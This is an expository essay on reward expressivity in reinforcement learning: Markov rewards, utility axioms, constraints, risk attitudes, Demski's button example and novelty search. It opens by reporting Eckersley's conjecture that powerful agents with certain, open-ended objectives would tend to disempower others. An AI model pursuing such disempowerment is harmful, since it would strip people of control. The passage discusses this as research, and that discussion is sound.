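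Eckersley concludes that AI systems shouldn't use completely ordered objectives for high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as how to share out scarce medical care. He also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives will do so only to those who probably threaten a wide range of objectives.

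Some philosophers instead give up one of the principles. They accept that a vast population with lives barely worth living can be better than a small one with superb lives, which removes the last step of the cycle. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build this view into a machine while people disagree so much about it. But his own proposal isn't neutral, since it withholds support from two of the principles, where the other solution rejects one. The theorem shows that the four principles conflict, but not that the right response is to leave some options unranked.

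### Choosing without preferring

One objection is that an agent has to do something even when its objective leaves its options unranked. A hospital with one free bed and two patients will either give the bed to one of them or leave it empty. Eckersley calls this the largest difficulty with his proposal. The system could ask a human, choose at random, look for a clearly better option or do nothing, and he concedes that none of these is ideal. Asking a human takes time, and leaving the bed empty may be worse than giving it to either patient.

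The reply shows that the hospital will choose an option, but not that it prefers that option. Thornley makes the same point about agents in general: an agent that chooses arbitrarily between two options doesn't necessarily find them equally good.

The distinction can affect behaviour. Suppose the hospital tosses a coin to choose between the two patients. If it counts the two outcomes as equally good, it should stop tossing the coin when one patient's prospects get slightly worse. If it leaves them unranked, it may keep tossing the coin. We can tell which is true from a series of slightly different decisions, but not from a single one.

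Dewey's construction still works here if the coin tosses count as observations. However, it gives a 0 to the outcome the coin didn't select, even though the hospital never considered that outcome worse.

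## Goals about sequences, constraints and risk

Some goals rank every option but can't be split into scores for single steps. Suppose a hospital robot alternates between cleaning the ward and the kitchen, using either a red cloth or a blue one each time. To avoid carrying germs between rooms, the hospital wants it to use a different colour in each room, but doesn't mind which colour goes where. If the robot always uses the same colour in the same room, it has four possible policies, two of which are acceptable.

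A Markov reward for this robot depends only on the room and the cloth, so it consists of four numbers. Suppose we try 5 for red in the ward, 3 for blue in the ward, 2 for red in the kitchen and 6 for blue in the kitchen:

| Ward | Kitchen | Acceptable? | Reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | Yes | 5 + 6 = 11 |
| Blue | Red | Yes | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Red | Red | No | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| Blue | Blue | No | 3 + 6 = 9 |

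One acceptable policy scores highest, but the other scores lowest. The scores of the two acceptable policies add up to 16, and so do those of the two unacceptable ones. The two sums would be equal whatever numbers we chose, because each pair of policies uses each of the four numbers exactly once. So the acceptable policies can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones. Discounting later rewards doesn't help, since it only multiplies both ward numbers by one factor and both kitchen numbers by another.

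Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) give an abstract version of this example in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. Their agent has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are 12 (action 1 in the first state, action 2 in the second) and 21 (the reverse). They point out that the task remains inexpressible even if the designer can also choose how the actions affect the next state. If 12 and 21 are both optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so 11 and 22 are optimal too.

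Abel and colleagues consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of histories of a fixed length. For each kind, they prove that some environment contains a task that no Markov reward expresses. They don't prove this for every environment. If the robot had only one room to clean, for instance, we could express any set of acceptable cloths by giving a reward of 1 to those cloths and 0 to the rest. An informal summary by Abel and Ho nevertheless claims that every environment contains such a task.

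They also describe a second type of failure. Suppose the robot never leaves the ward, and the hospital accepts only the policy that would use red in the kitchen if the robot got there. No Markov reward can rank this policy above one that would use blue there, because the robot behaves the same way under both. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that policies are equally good if they lead to the same lottery over histories. This assumption is sensible for most goals, though the hospital might have a reason to care what the robot would do if somebody carried it into the kitchen.

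### Finding a reward or showing that none exists

Abel and colleagues provide an algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward if one exists and otherwise reports that none does. For each relevant policy, it computes how often the policy takes each action in each state, giving later visits less weight. The policy's value is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. Requiring one policy to beat another therefore gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and linear programming, a standard technique, can solve many of these at once. The algorithm requires all acceptable policies to have the same value and looks for rewards that put the other policies as far below that value as possible.

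The algorithm needs to check only the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. This is enough because improving any worse policy one state at a time eventually makes it optimal, and on the way it must pass through one of these neighbours. For the cleaning robot, the largest possible gap between the acceptable policies and their neighbours is zero, so the algorithm reports failure. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But if the designer may use only a fixed, finite list of reward values, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases.

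Requiring all acceptable policies to have equal value rules out some simple tasks. Suppose the hospital objects only to using blue in both rooms. No Markov reward gives the other three policies the same value and this one less, because if three of the totals are equal, the fourth must be equal too. But a reward of 1 for red and 0 for blue gives the acceptable policies values of 2, 1 and 1, and the unacceptable one 0. A Markov reward can therefore express this task if acceptable policies only have to be better than the rest, but not if they must all be optimal.

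Abel and colleagues tested how common inexpressible tasks are by running the algorithm on small environments. Most had four states and three actions, which gives 81 deterministic policies. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, no Markov reward could express some of the sets, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. This shows that failures can occur without a carefully built environment. It is weaker evidence of how often designers will meet them, because people don't choose goals by picking policies at random.

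A second experiment used a four-by-three grid with a goal, a fire and a wall, where 35% of moves slipped sideways. Only two very cautious policies were acceptable. Next to the fire, both move at right angles to the risky direction and rely on slips to make progress. The researchers trained a standard learning program 50 times, for 250 episodes of ten steps each. With the reward from their algorithm, the program quickly learned an acceptable policy. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, its policy never quite matched either acceptable one. The usual reward expresses a different objective, so Abel and colleagues don't conclude that it is worse.

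A reward that works in one environment may also fail in another. Suppose an agent should take action 1 in state X and action 2 in state Y. If action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state, a reward for being in X produces the right behaviour. If the effects of the actions are reversed, the designer has to reward being in Y instead. No reward that depends only on the state works in both environments. The designer could reward the actions directly in this case, but Abel and colleagues suspect that such rewards would fail for other tasks.

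### The fifth axiom

According to Bowling and colleagues' Markov Reward Theorem, a goal expressed as preferences over lotteries of histories has a Markov reward if and only if those preferences satisfy the four von Neumann and Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, Temporal γ-Indifference.

Let t be a single step, consisting of an observation and an action. Let A and B be any lotteries over what comes next, and write tA for "first t, then A". The axiom requires every step t to have a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 such that, for all A and B,

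[1/(1 + γ(t))] tA + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] B ~ [1/(1 + γ(t))] tB + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] A

The fractions are probabilities, and ~ means "is equally as good as". If γ(t) is 1, for example, the agent is indifferent between two coin flips, one between tA and B and the other between tB and A. Both give it an even chance of going through t, and it doesn't care whether t delays A or B.

The formula is easier to read in terms of utilities. Averaging the utilities on each side and rearranging gives

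u(tA) − u(tB) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

Putting the same step in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them by a factor that depends only on that step, but can't reverse the difference.

The reward follows in one line. Let B be the empty history, in which nothing more happens, and give it a utility of 0. Then tB is just t, and for any history h the equation becomes

u(th) = u(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

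So the reward for each step is the utility of that step on its own, and γ(t) discounts everything after it. This is broader than the usual definition, which uses the same discount at every step.

The cleaning robot's task violates the axiom because the formula would require contradictory rankings of red and blue in the kitchen. After red in the ward, blue in the kitchen is better than red, so by the formula blue must also be better on its own. After blue in the ward, red in the kitchen is better, so red must be better on its own.

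Many ordinary goals depend on order in the same way. Posting a letter is a good idea only after putting a stamp on it. But an agent can see whether the letter has a stamp, so it can have a Markov reward for posting stamped letters. The difficulty arises only when something that matters to the goal has left no trace in what the agent now observes, as when the robot is in the kitchen and can't see which cloth it used in the ward.

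### Limits on expected harm

Some goals violate one of the four older axioms, and even a score for whole histories can't encode them. Suppose a company has two options. The safe one, S, pays 0 and does no harm. The risky one, R, pays 10 and does 1 unit of harm. The company wants to earn as much as possible, but its expected harm may not exceed 0.5.

If the agent chooses R with probability p, its expected pay is 10p and its expected harm is p. The best plan is therefore to choose R half the time, which pays 5 on average and just meets the limit. But, as with rock, paper, scissors, if S and R each have a fixed score, the average score of an even mixture can't be higher than both.

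Subtracting a penalty for harm doesn't solve this. R alone is best if the penalty is less than 10 per unit, and S alone is best if it is more than 10. At exactly 10, R, S and every mixture of them score 0, so the best plan ties with R, which exceeds the limit.

A function on policies has no such difficulty. If any plan within the limit is better than any plan that exceeds it, and smaller excesses are better than larger ones, we can use

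f(p) = 10p if p is at most 0.5

f(p) = −p if p is more than 0.5

This function assigns 5 to the even mixture, 0 to S and −1 to R. It isn't continuous, because its value falls from 5 to below −0.5 as soon as p passes 0.5. Any function for this goal must have a similar jump, since every plan over the limit has to score less than S.

The company's preferences violate independence. It prefers S to R because R exceeds the limit. Independence requires that it still prefer S to an even mixture of S and R, but it prefers the mixture. Its preferences also violate continuity. The company prefers the even mixture to S, and S to R, so continuity requires some combination of the even mixture and R to be exactly as good as S. No combination is, because adding any chance of R to the even mixture exceeds the limit. Bowling and colleagues demonstrate both violations with a similar example, and credit Csaba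 Szepesvári with showing in 2020 that one generally can't turn constrained problems into ordinary reward problems.

Defenders of expected utility can object that this goal is strange. Suppose the company tosses a coin to choose between S and R. If it then applies its limit afresh, the best plan is again an even mixture, so it wants to toss again, however the coin landed. To act at all, it has to assess the limit from before the first toss and stick to the result. This is a fair criticism of the goal as a guide to a single decision. It is weaker when the company makes thousands of similar decisions and a regulator limits the total harm, because choosing R in half the cases is then sensible.

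A limit that applies to each individual outcome is easier to encode. If the company may never do more than 0.5 units of harm, R is forbidden, and giving R a score of −1 is enough to encode the limit.

### Several objectives

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask when an agent can replace several Markov rewards with a single one. They require the single reward to rank all policies correctly, not only to have the right optimal policy. Requiring only the right optimal policy would be easy to satisfy, because any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some Markov reward. It would also be of limited use, because in a complicated environment the agent will probably never find the optimal policy, and a reward that ranks the other policies wrongly could lead it to a bad one.

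They prove that a single Markov reward can do this only if the goal amounts to maximising a weighted sum of the original rewards. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes four goals that they use as examples:

- maximising the first reward and using later ones only to break ties
- maximising whichever reward has the lowest total
- meeting as many minimum targets as possible
- maximising one reward while another stays above a minimum

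A Markov reward can't express the goal of raising the lowest total, because the value of each gain depends on the earlier ones. A parent who wants two children to have the same number of sweets, for example, gives the next one to whichever child has fewer. A fitness function on policies can still express such a goal, as it could in Vamplew and colleagues' example of the three plans.

The theorem is related to one that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Harsanyi considered a group whose preferences, like those of its members, follow expected utility. If the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Skalse and Abate had to prove their version separately because an agent in a given environment can produce only some of the possible lotteries over histories.

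### Attitudes to risk

Most people would take $900,000 for certain over an even chance of $2,000,000, although the gamble pays more on average. Economists explain this by saying that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. A utility function can express this easily for a single payment, but if the money arrives in steps, the reward for each step must depend on the others.

Suppose the value of a total is its square root, and an agent receives 9 and then 16. The 9 is worth 3 and the total of 25 is worth 5, so the 16 adds 2. If the agent had received nothing first, the 16 would have added 4. The reward for the second payment therefore depends on the first, and a Markov reward can't represent this unless the agent's current state includes how much it already has.

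Skalse and Abate prove a general version for a fixed discount factor of at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable histories in the same order, their totals can differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. So no other Markov reward can give each history the square root, the logarithm or any other standard risk-averse transformation of its original total.

The fixed discount matters here. Bowling and colleagues let the discount vary from step to step, and this makes room for one kind of risk aversion. Suppose a total of T is worth 1 − 1/2^T, so that totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3 are worth 0, 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8. Each step that pays 1 can then have a reward of 1/2 and halve the weight of everything after it, because

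1/2 + 1/2 × (1 − 1/2^T) = 1 − 1/2^(T+1)

A step that pays nothing has a reward of 0 and does not change the later weights. The square root has no such formula, because how a payment affects later steps depends on the total as well as on the payment itself.

The theorem also covers all conceivable histories, including those the environment makes impossible. Skalse and Abate note that if each state can be reached in only one way, as in a branching tree, the state determines which history led to it. A Markov reward can then express any transformation of the total. They don't count this as a real solution, because the designer would need to know the environment in detail and would have to start again if the environment changed.

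Another approach to risk is to maximise the average total minus a penalty for variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1 for itself. With a penalty of 4 times the variance, its options include:

| Policy | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
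| Choose the opposite of the first number | Always 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second policy is better, but the agent has to remember the first number. Bowling and colleagues say that adding it to the state solves the problem. This gives a Markov reward that makes the second policy optimal, but it doesn't reproduce the whole ranking. Under the same formula, a certain 0 scores 0, a certain 1 scores 1, and an even chance of either scores 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5, which is lower than both. As with the company's limit, no average of fixed scores can produce this ranking. The agent would also prefer a certain 0 to an even chance of 0 or 1. Few people would endorse this preference, so this goal is weaker evidence against expected utility than the limit on harm.

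### What the agent could have done

Skalse and Abate also discuss what they call modal tasks, which depend on what is possible and not only on what happens. For example, a robot may be instructed to always be able to return to its starting point. It must avoid places from which it couldn't return, even if it never goes back.

A Markov reward can express the goal of avoiding places with no way back in any single environment with known rules, since the designer can list those places and penalise the robot for entering them. But the same list will be wrong in a building with different doors. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward expresses a modal task correctly in every environment, unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible.

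A designer might want such a goal because a simulation rarely matches the real world exactly. A robot that has learned only to avoid unsafe places may go up to the edge of one, and enter it if the simulation had the edge slightly wrong. The robot has some margin for error if it instead learns to avoid places from which it could quickly get into danger.

This problem also disappears if each point consists of a history together with the rules of its environment, because the function can then depend on whether there was a way back. But the agent has to know or learn those rules before it can tell how well it is doing.

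Skalse and Abate stress that a goal can lack a Markov reward and still be learnable. Researchers have built learning programs that use something other than a single Markov reward to handle tie-breaking rewards, constraints, some kinds of risk aversion and avoiding side effects.

### Seventeen ways to state an objective

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways to specify an objective in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They settle all 289 ordered pairs, including each formalism paired with itself. Some of the main formalisms have the following limits:

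| Formalism | How it scores a policy | Something it can't express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Expected discounted sum of step rewards | A goal where a tiny change in the policy must make a sudden difference |
| Reward machine | The same, but rewards also depend on a small finite memory | The same |
| Limit average | Long-run average reward per step | Any difference that shows only in the early steps |
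| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a statement about the whole history is true | A strict order of three deterministic policies where nothing is random |
| Function on histories | Expected score of the whole history | "Make this history at least 50% likely; more doesn't matter" |
| Function on policies | Any number for each policy | Some lexicographic rankings |

A function on histories can express every goal that Markov rewards, reward machines and temporal logic can. It can't express the 50% goal or the company's limit, because making a history that scores higher than the others more likely always raises the average score. A function on policies can express the 50% goal. A direct ranking of policies is more expressive than all 16 other methods, and can express every goal by definition because it doesn't have to use numbers.

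The less expressive formalisms can't be ranked in a single order. Limit averages, temporal logic and reward machines can each express something that the other two can't. If we add rewards with a bonus or penalty for how a policy randomises, and rewards whose expected total is passed through a further function, each of the five can still express something that the other four can't.

Subramani and colleagues also find that some formalisms that look different are equally expressive. For example, any function on histories is equivalent to a Markov reward followed by a transformation of the total. The designer picks rewards that give every history a different total, so the transformation can map each total to the score of its history. This is correct but has no practical use, because the transformation must already contain the score of every history. Another equivalence needs a separate reward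 for every combination of a state, an action and a next state, which makes 400 rewards for an environment with ten states and four actions.

They conclude that no formalism is both highly expressive and easy to optimise with current methods. They prove the expressiveness results but only suspect that the most expressive formalisms are intractable, and they leave the trade-off to future work. Their comparison also assumes a constant discount and policies that depend only on the current state. Some of the results might change for an agent with memory, which could have more policies to rank.

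### The price of a larger domain

The main reply to all these examples is that Markov rewards fail only because the state omits relevant information. The cleaning robot's state needs to include the colour of the last cloth it used. The robot can then receive 1 whenever it switches cloth colour on entering a room and 0 otherwise, so both acceptable policies get the maximum reward. Bowling and colleagues mention a general procedure, published in 2022, for building such states.

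If we don't know what information to add to the state, we can add the whole history. The four older axioms already guarantee a reward that may depend on all of it. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that computing this reward generally requires complete memory of the past, which an agent with limited resources may not have.

The number of states a fitness function must cover depends on how much of the past matters to the goal. For the thermostat owner who allowed four switches an hour, a function covering a single hour only has to track the temperature, whether the boiler is on, and whether there have been 0, 1, 2, 3 or at least 4 switches so far. With 30 possible temperatures, that makes 30 × 2 × 5 = 300 states, instead of the roughly 10^117 histories that seemed necessary.

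Other goals depend on a history that has no short summary. A radio station that never wants to repeat a song must remember which ones it has played, and with 1,000 songs there are 2^1000 possible sets, or about 10^301. One set can be stored as 1,000 yes-or-no entries, but learning what to do is harder, because a program that learns separately about each set will almost never see the same one twice. Abel and colleagues give this as a reason to doubt that rewards based on whole histories are a reasonable target for learning. A program can still learn if it recognises that many sets call for similar choices, but that ability has to come from its design rather than from the reward.

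Goals defined over policies are even harder to optimise than goals defined over histories. With a Markov reward, an agent can summarise the whole future from a state in a single number and improve its decisions one at a time. Abel and Ho consider this one of the main advantages of Markov rewards, since many planning and learning algorithms depend on it. An arbitrary function on policies doesn't generally allow this, so the agent may have to judge a complete policy before it learns anything about a single step.

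Researchers have recently looked for small additions that cover many goals at once. Abel and Ho cite a 2025 study in which Ávila Pires and colleagues add a "stock" to the state, roughly a record of the reward so far. The agent can then pursue goals such as keeping a total within a range. The same record would be enough for the agent with the square-root utility, because the effect of the next payment depends only on the total so far.

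Ringstrom and Schrater (2025) argue for a different solution in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*. Their example is a honey badger that must bring honey and flowers to a friend, find a key to a mountain pass and drink often enough to stay alive. Its full state combines its position, hydration level and list of completed errands. They say that reward functions are hard to define on such large combined spaces, and that the values an agent computes from them no longer hold when the reward or the world changes.

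They propose to do without rewards. One function gives the probability g that an action achieves the goal, another gives the probability c that it respects the constraints, and the agent maximises its chance of achieving the goal before violating a constraint. From any state, that chance is

g × c + (1 − g) × c × (the expected chance from the next state)

Suppose an action has a 30% chance of achieving the goal and a 90% chance of respecting the constraints, and the chance of success from the next state is 50%. The overall chance of success is then 0.27 + 0.63 × 0.5 = 0.585.

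This formula has the same form as the one in Bowling and colleagues' theorem, with g × c as the reward and (1 − g) × c as the discount. So the chance of success is the expected total of a Markov reward, if the discount can vary from step to step. Ringstrom and Schrater add a preference for faster success when two actions are equally likely to succeed. They also record when and where each success or failure would happen, which a single total omits. Their case against rewards is therefore mostly about what an agent can reuse and what people can check, and much less about which goals a number can express.

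## Goals with no fixed target or no complete set of outcomes

Scoring whole histories or policies assumes that there is a complete set of them to score and that the goal stays the same while the agent pursues it. Some agents seem to violate one of these assumptions. Someone planning a holiday doesn't have an opinion about every way the universe could go, and a curious traveller loses interest in a place once she has explored it.

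### Preferences about events

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski addresses the problem of incomplete outcomes by arguing against a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, possible worlds are complete physical descriptions of the universe, and a rational agent's utility function gives each world a number that a computer could calculate to any desired accuracy.

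An agent that cares about beauty would then need a function that detects beauty in a list of particle positions. Demski prefers to start from what the agent can think about. Tables and chairs then have the same standing as quarks, because the agent infers both from experience. He finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function, even approximately, but easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions, such as "I will have dinner with Ann tonight".

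The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory of such preferences in the 1960s. Their agent ranks propositions, and the value of a proposition is called its desirability. If a proposition p can come true in several ways that exclude one another, its desirability is the average of theirs, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each way is if p is true:

Des(p) = P(p₁ given p) × Des(p₁) + P(p₂ given p) × Des(p₂) + ...

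*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of someone who prefers visiting the Museum of Jurassic Technology to visiting the Getty Museum. Visiting one or the other should rank between the two. Suppose visiting the Jurassic museum has a desirability of 10 and visiting the Getty has a desirability of 4. If she visits one of them, she thinks there is a 25% chance that it will be the Jurassic. Visiting one or the other then has a desirability of 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.5.

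She can also split the Getty visit into a quiet one, worth 6, and a crowded one, worth 3. If the chance of quiet is 1/3, the visit is still worth 4 on average. In Bolker's version, she can always split a proposition further, for example by how another coin toss would land. No description is complete, so a utility function has no complete worlds to assign values to.

An older theory by the statistician Leonard Savage requires the agent to rank every pairing of circumstances with consequences, even absurd ones such as a nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. Jeffrey and Bolker's agent ranks only propositions she considers possible, which can include propositions about her own actions.

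This theory is more compatible with fitness functions than Demski's title suggests. Bolker proved that a desirability function exists if the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous and meet two further conditions. The museum example illustrates one of these. The other is technical and concerns when two propositions are equally probable. *Decision Theory* quotes Jeffrey's admission that it "is there because we need it".

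The desirability function assigns a real number to each proposition, and the propositions form a metric space if the distance between two of them is the probability that exactly one is true. For example, if the museum visitor has a 10% chance of going to the Jurassic museum, a 30% chance of going to the Getty and no chance of going to both, then "I visit one of the museums" is 0.1 away from "I visit the Getty".

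Jeffrey and Bolker keep the real-valued function but change the points. They still need complete preferences, so their theorem doesn't help the music teacher who can't rank her two job offers. Their numbers are also less informative than von Neumann and Morgenstern's. According to *Decision Theory*, two probability functions can fit the same preferences over propositions while disagreeing about which of two propositions is more probable. Choosing a zero and a unit also doesn't fix the desirabilities unless the preferences are unbounded.

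### A button to press some day

Demski's main example of a goal that reductive utility excludes is pressing a button at some time. The agent can choose any day, and waiting one more day does no harm, but it fails if it never presses. He gives success 10 and failure −10. We can use 1 and 0 instead, and define a function on endless histories:

U(h) = 1 if the agent presses the button on some day in h

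U(h) = 0 if it never does

This function is an ordinal encoding of the goal, but it is not continuous under the distance used for Dewey's construction, in which two histories that first differ at step n are 1/2^n apart. A history with a single press on day 10 is 1/1,024 away from the history with no press, and one with a single press on day 100 is less than 10^−30 away. As the press comes later, these histories get as close as we like to the one with no press, but they all score 1 and it scores 0.

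U is therefore discontinuous. Every other ordinal encoding of this goal is also discontinuous, because it must assign the same number to all histories with a press and a lower number to the one history without a press.

A program that reads the history day by day can't compute U either. It can print 1 when it finds a press, but if there isn't one, it has to keep reading forever. If it stopped after a million blank days and printed 0, it would be wrong for a history in which the first press comes the next day. A program that stops has read only finitely many days, so later days can't affect its answer. Any function that such a program can compute to any desired accuracy must therefore be continuous under this distance.

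Anyone who insists on computable utility functions must say that nobody can rationally have this goal. Demski replies that the agent never needs to evaluate a whole history. It only needs a probability that it will ever press the button, which it updates as time passes. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never press, 1/4 that it will first press on day 1, 1/8 on day 2, and so on. The probability that it will ever press is then 1/2 at the start, 1/3 after one day without a press, 1/5 after two and 1/9 after three. This probability is also the expected value of U, and it is easy to compute. Pressing now has an expected value of 1, so the agent presses immediately.

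In a review of Demski's post, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objects that this works only because the probabilities are convenient. Suppose somebody picks a computer program at random by tossing coins, runs it, and presses the button on day n if the program stops after n steps. We can compute the chance of a press on any particular day. But the chance that the button is ever pressed is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute to arbitrary accuracy. In this case, the expected value is as hard to compute as U. Kosoy also doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions.

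Demski's preferred approach lets the agent revise its expectations in any way that a clever bettor couldn't exploit too easily, without requiring exact probabilities. He concedes that if waiting had some benefit, such an agent might believe every day that it would press the button later and never press it.

If waiting has a benefit, there may be no best plan. Suppose pressing on day n scores 1 − 1/2^n and never pressing scores 0. Pressing a day later always scores higher. A fitness function ranks all these histories correctly, but it has no maximum for the agent to aim at.

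Demski later admitted that he had set up a "false dichotomy" by combining several separate claims. One can define utility on events without wanting it to be uncomputable, and U is an uncomputable function defined on complete histories. The button is therefore a good objection to requiring utility functions to be computable or continuous, but the goal in this example still has a fitness function, U.

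### Staying alive

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* recommends treating learning as adaptation rather than as finding the solution to a task. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025, revised 2026), Hamidi and Deacon use evolutionary theory to explain what adaptation involves. They accept Bowling and colleagues' theorem about Markov rewards but argue that living things violate two of its axioms, completeness and independence.

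Hamidi and Deacon begin with completeness. They argue that an organism's ultimate goal is to survive long enough to replicate. The organism has to pass a threshold rather than maximise anything, which the economist Herbert Simon called "satisficing". They conclude that this goal "admits no complete preference ordering", and so no reward function can represent it.

Satisficing is one of the easiest goals to encode, and a goal with a threshold can still rank every outcome. We can give 1 to every life in which the organism replicates and 0 to every other life. Any two lives then either have the same value or one is better, so the ranking is complete. It also extends to lotteries, because a 60% chance of replicating is better than a 50% chance.

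Their case for incompleteness must therefore rest on their other claim, that evolution fills many niches whose occupants we can't rank. They argue that grass and grasshoppers live such different lives that there is no fact about which is better. This may well be true, but completeness is a condition on an agent's preferences, and no agent is choosing between life as grass and life as a grasshopper. A grasshopper at most has preferences about its own possible futures. Evolution produced both species, but Hamidi and Deacon themselves say that evolution has no purposes and so can't be the agent.

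They could avoid this objection by placing the niches inside a single agent. They discuss theories in which patterns of brain activity copy themselves, vary and compete within one lifetime. A person with such a brain might develop several ways of living and rank none above the others. Her preferences would then be incomplete, like the music teacher's. But the evidence for this would have to come from her choices, not from the variety of species. One test is whether a small improvement to one option is enough to make her choose it.

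Their argument about independence concerns an animal's more immediate goals, such as keeping its temperature and acidity within bounds. They grant that a fixed formula can combine many such goals into one number, but they say these goals are a problem because they are limits. Their example is gathering food while keeping risk below a set limit, which violates independence for the same reason as the company's limit on expected harm.

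However, a lethal limit applies to what actually happens to an animal, such as how hot it gets, and not to an average across its possible futures. Suppose a bird has a 30% chance of starving if it stays in its nest. If it forages, it won't starve but has a 20% chance of being killed by a hawk. Scoring survival as 1 and death as 0 gives an average of 0.7 for staying and 0.8 for foraging, so the bird should forage, and this way of scoring satisfies independence. To violate independence, the bird would need a separate cap on the risk from hawks, say 10%, that it respected even when exceeding it would improve its overall chance of survival. Some animals may behave like this, but the fact that they can die of heat or cold doesn't show that they do.

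Hamidi and Deacon also trace the origin of rewards to the body's need to keep itself within certain bounds, then to evolution, and finally to the physical conditions that let something maintain and copy itself. This could explain why an organism has its goals, but it has little bearing on whether those goals have a numerical form, because a goal can have a numerical form wherever it came from.

### Searching for novelty

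Hamidi and Deacon draw on a family of computer programs that give a better example of a moving target. The best known is novelty search, which the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008) and described more fully in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011).

Novelty search breeds candidates as other evolutionary programs do, but scores each one by how much its behaviour differs from earlier behaviour. The score of a candidate x is

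ρ(x) = the average distance from x to its k nearest neighbours

The programmer chooses the number of neighbours, k, and a distance between behaviours. The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive, which permanently stores each candidate whose score exceeded a minimum when it first appeared.

For example, suppose robots move along a corridor, each robot's behaviour is the point where it stops, and k is 2. For simplicity, we take neighbours only from the archive, which contains robots that stopped at 0, 1 and 2 metres. A new robot that stops at 3 metres is 1 and 2 metres from its two nearest neighbours, so it scores 1.5. One that stops at 8 metres is 6 and 7 metres from the same two, so it scores 6.5.

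If the archive then gains robots that stopped at 8 and 9 metres, the next robot to stop at 8 metres is 0 and 1 metres from its nearest neighbours and scores only 0.5. A robot that stops at 3 metres still scores 1.5, so stopping at 3 metres now scores higher than stopping at 8, the reverse of the earlier ranking.

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on simulated robots that had a fixed time to get through a maze. Each robot had six sensors that measured the distance to obstacles and four that showed the rough direction of the goal. A small artificial neural network steered each robot. The same evolutionary program bred these networks in two ways, one favouring robots that finished closest to the goal and the other favouring novelty.

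Both mazes had dead ends close to the goal. Suppose one robot finishes in a dead end 2 metres from the goal, and another starts along the correct route but finishes 10 metres away. A program that rewards closeness keeps the first robot and discards the second. A program that rewards novelty soon stops rewarding robots for reaching the dead end, because the archive fills up with robots that went there.

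Novelty search took significantly fewer trials to find robots that could reach the goal than the program that rewarded closeness to the goal. It used the goal only to stop the search once a robot had reached it. In another experiment, novelty search produced simulated two-legged robots that walked significantly further than robots bred for walking. Lehman and Stanley say that their method won't solve every problem, but they argue that pursuing an objective can prevent a program from reaching it.

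The maze result is about how to search, and doesn't show that the designer's goal lacks a fitness function. The negative of the distance to the goal is one such function, since it is highest exactly where the designer wants the robot to finish. It works badly for a program that improves its robots in small steps, because the path to the highest value leads through lower ones.

Lehman and Stanley say that novelty search "explicitly maximizes novelty", and they calculate novelty from distances. While the archive stays the same, ρ is therefore a fitness function on a metric space. But no single function of the stopping point can describe the whole search, because it would have to rank 8 metres above 3 metres at one time and below it at another.

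We can fix this by making each point a pair of a behaviour and an archive. The score is then a fixed function with a one-line formula. So novelty search has a fitness function if that function may depend on the archive.

However, this function also compares behaviours across different archives. Stopping at 8 metres scores 6.5 with the short archive and 0.5 with the longer one. If a higher score means that the goal is better served, then deleting the longer archive's last two entries would serve the goal better, even though the robot still stops at 8 metres. Novelty search only compares candidates under the same archive, so if we added 100 to every score under the longer archive, the program would still breed from the same candidates. The function therefore contains rankings that aren't part of the goal.

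If the goal is to try as many different things as possible, we can score the whole search, rather than each outcome, by how many different things it has tried. Deleting entries from the archive of past attempts would then not raise the score, because the search would have tried nothing new. Someone who wants to visit every country has a goal of this kind, which stays the same even though her next destination keeps changing.

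### Goals that change

In other cases, the goal changes. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* describes a rat in a maze that prefers paths leading to food when hungry and paths leading to water when thirsty. No function of the path alone can fit both preferences, but a function of the path, the rat's hunger and its thirst can.

The paper's claim that an agent's states depend on its current goal raises a further problem, because the points of the space then seem to change with the goal. Someone who only wants to walk to the park can treat all routes as equivalent. If she also wants coffee on the way, she has to distinguish the routes that pass a café from those that don't. Her goal changes how she groups the routes, but the set of routes stays the same. The paper defines a goal much as Bowling and colleagues do, and the lotteries over histories can also stay the same while she groups them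 differently, so a function on those lotteries can still encode each of her goals.

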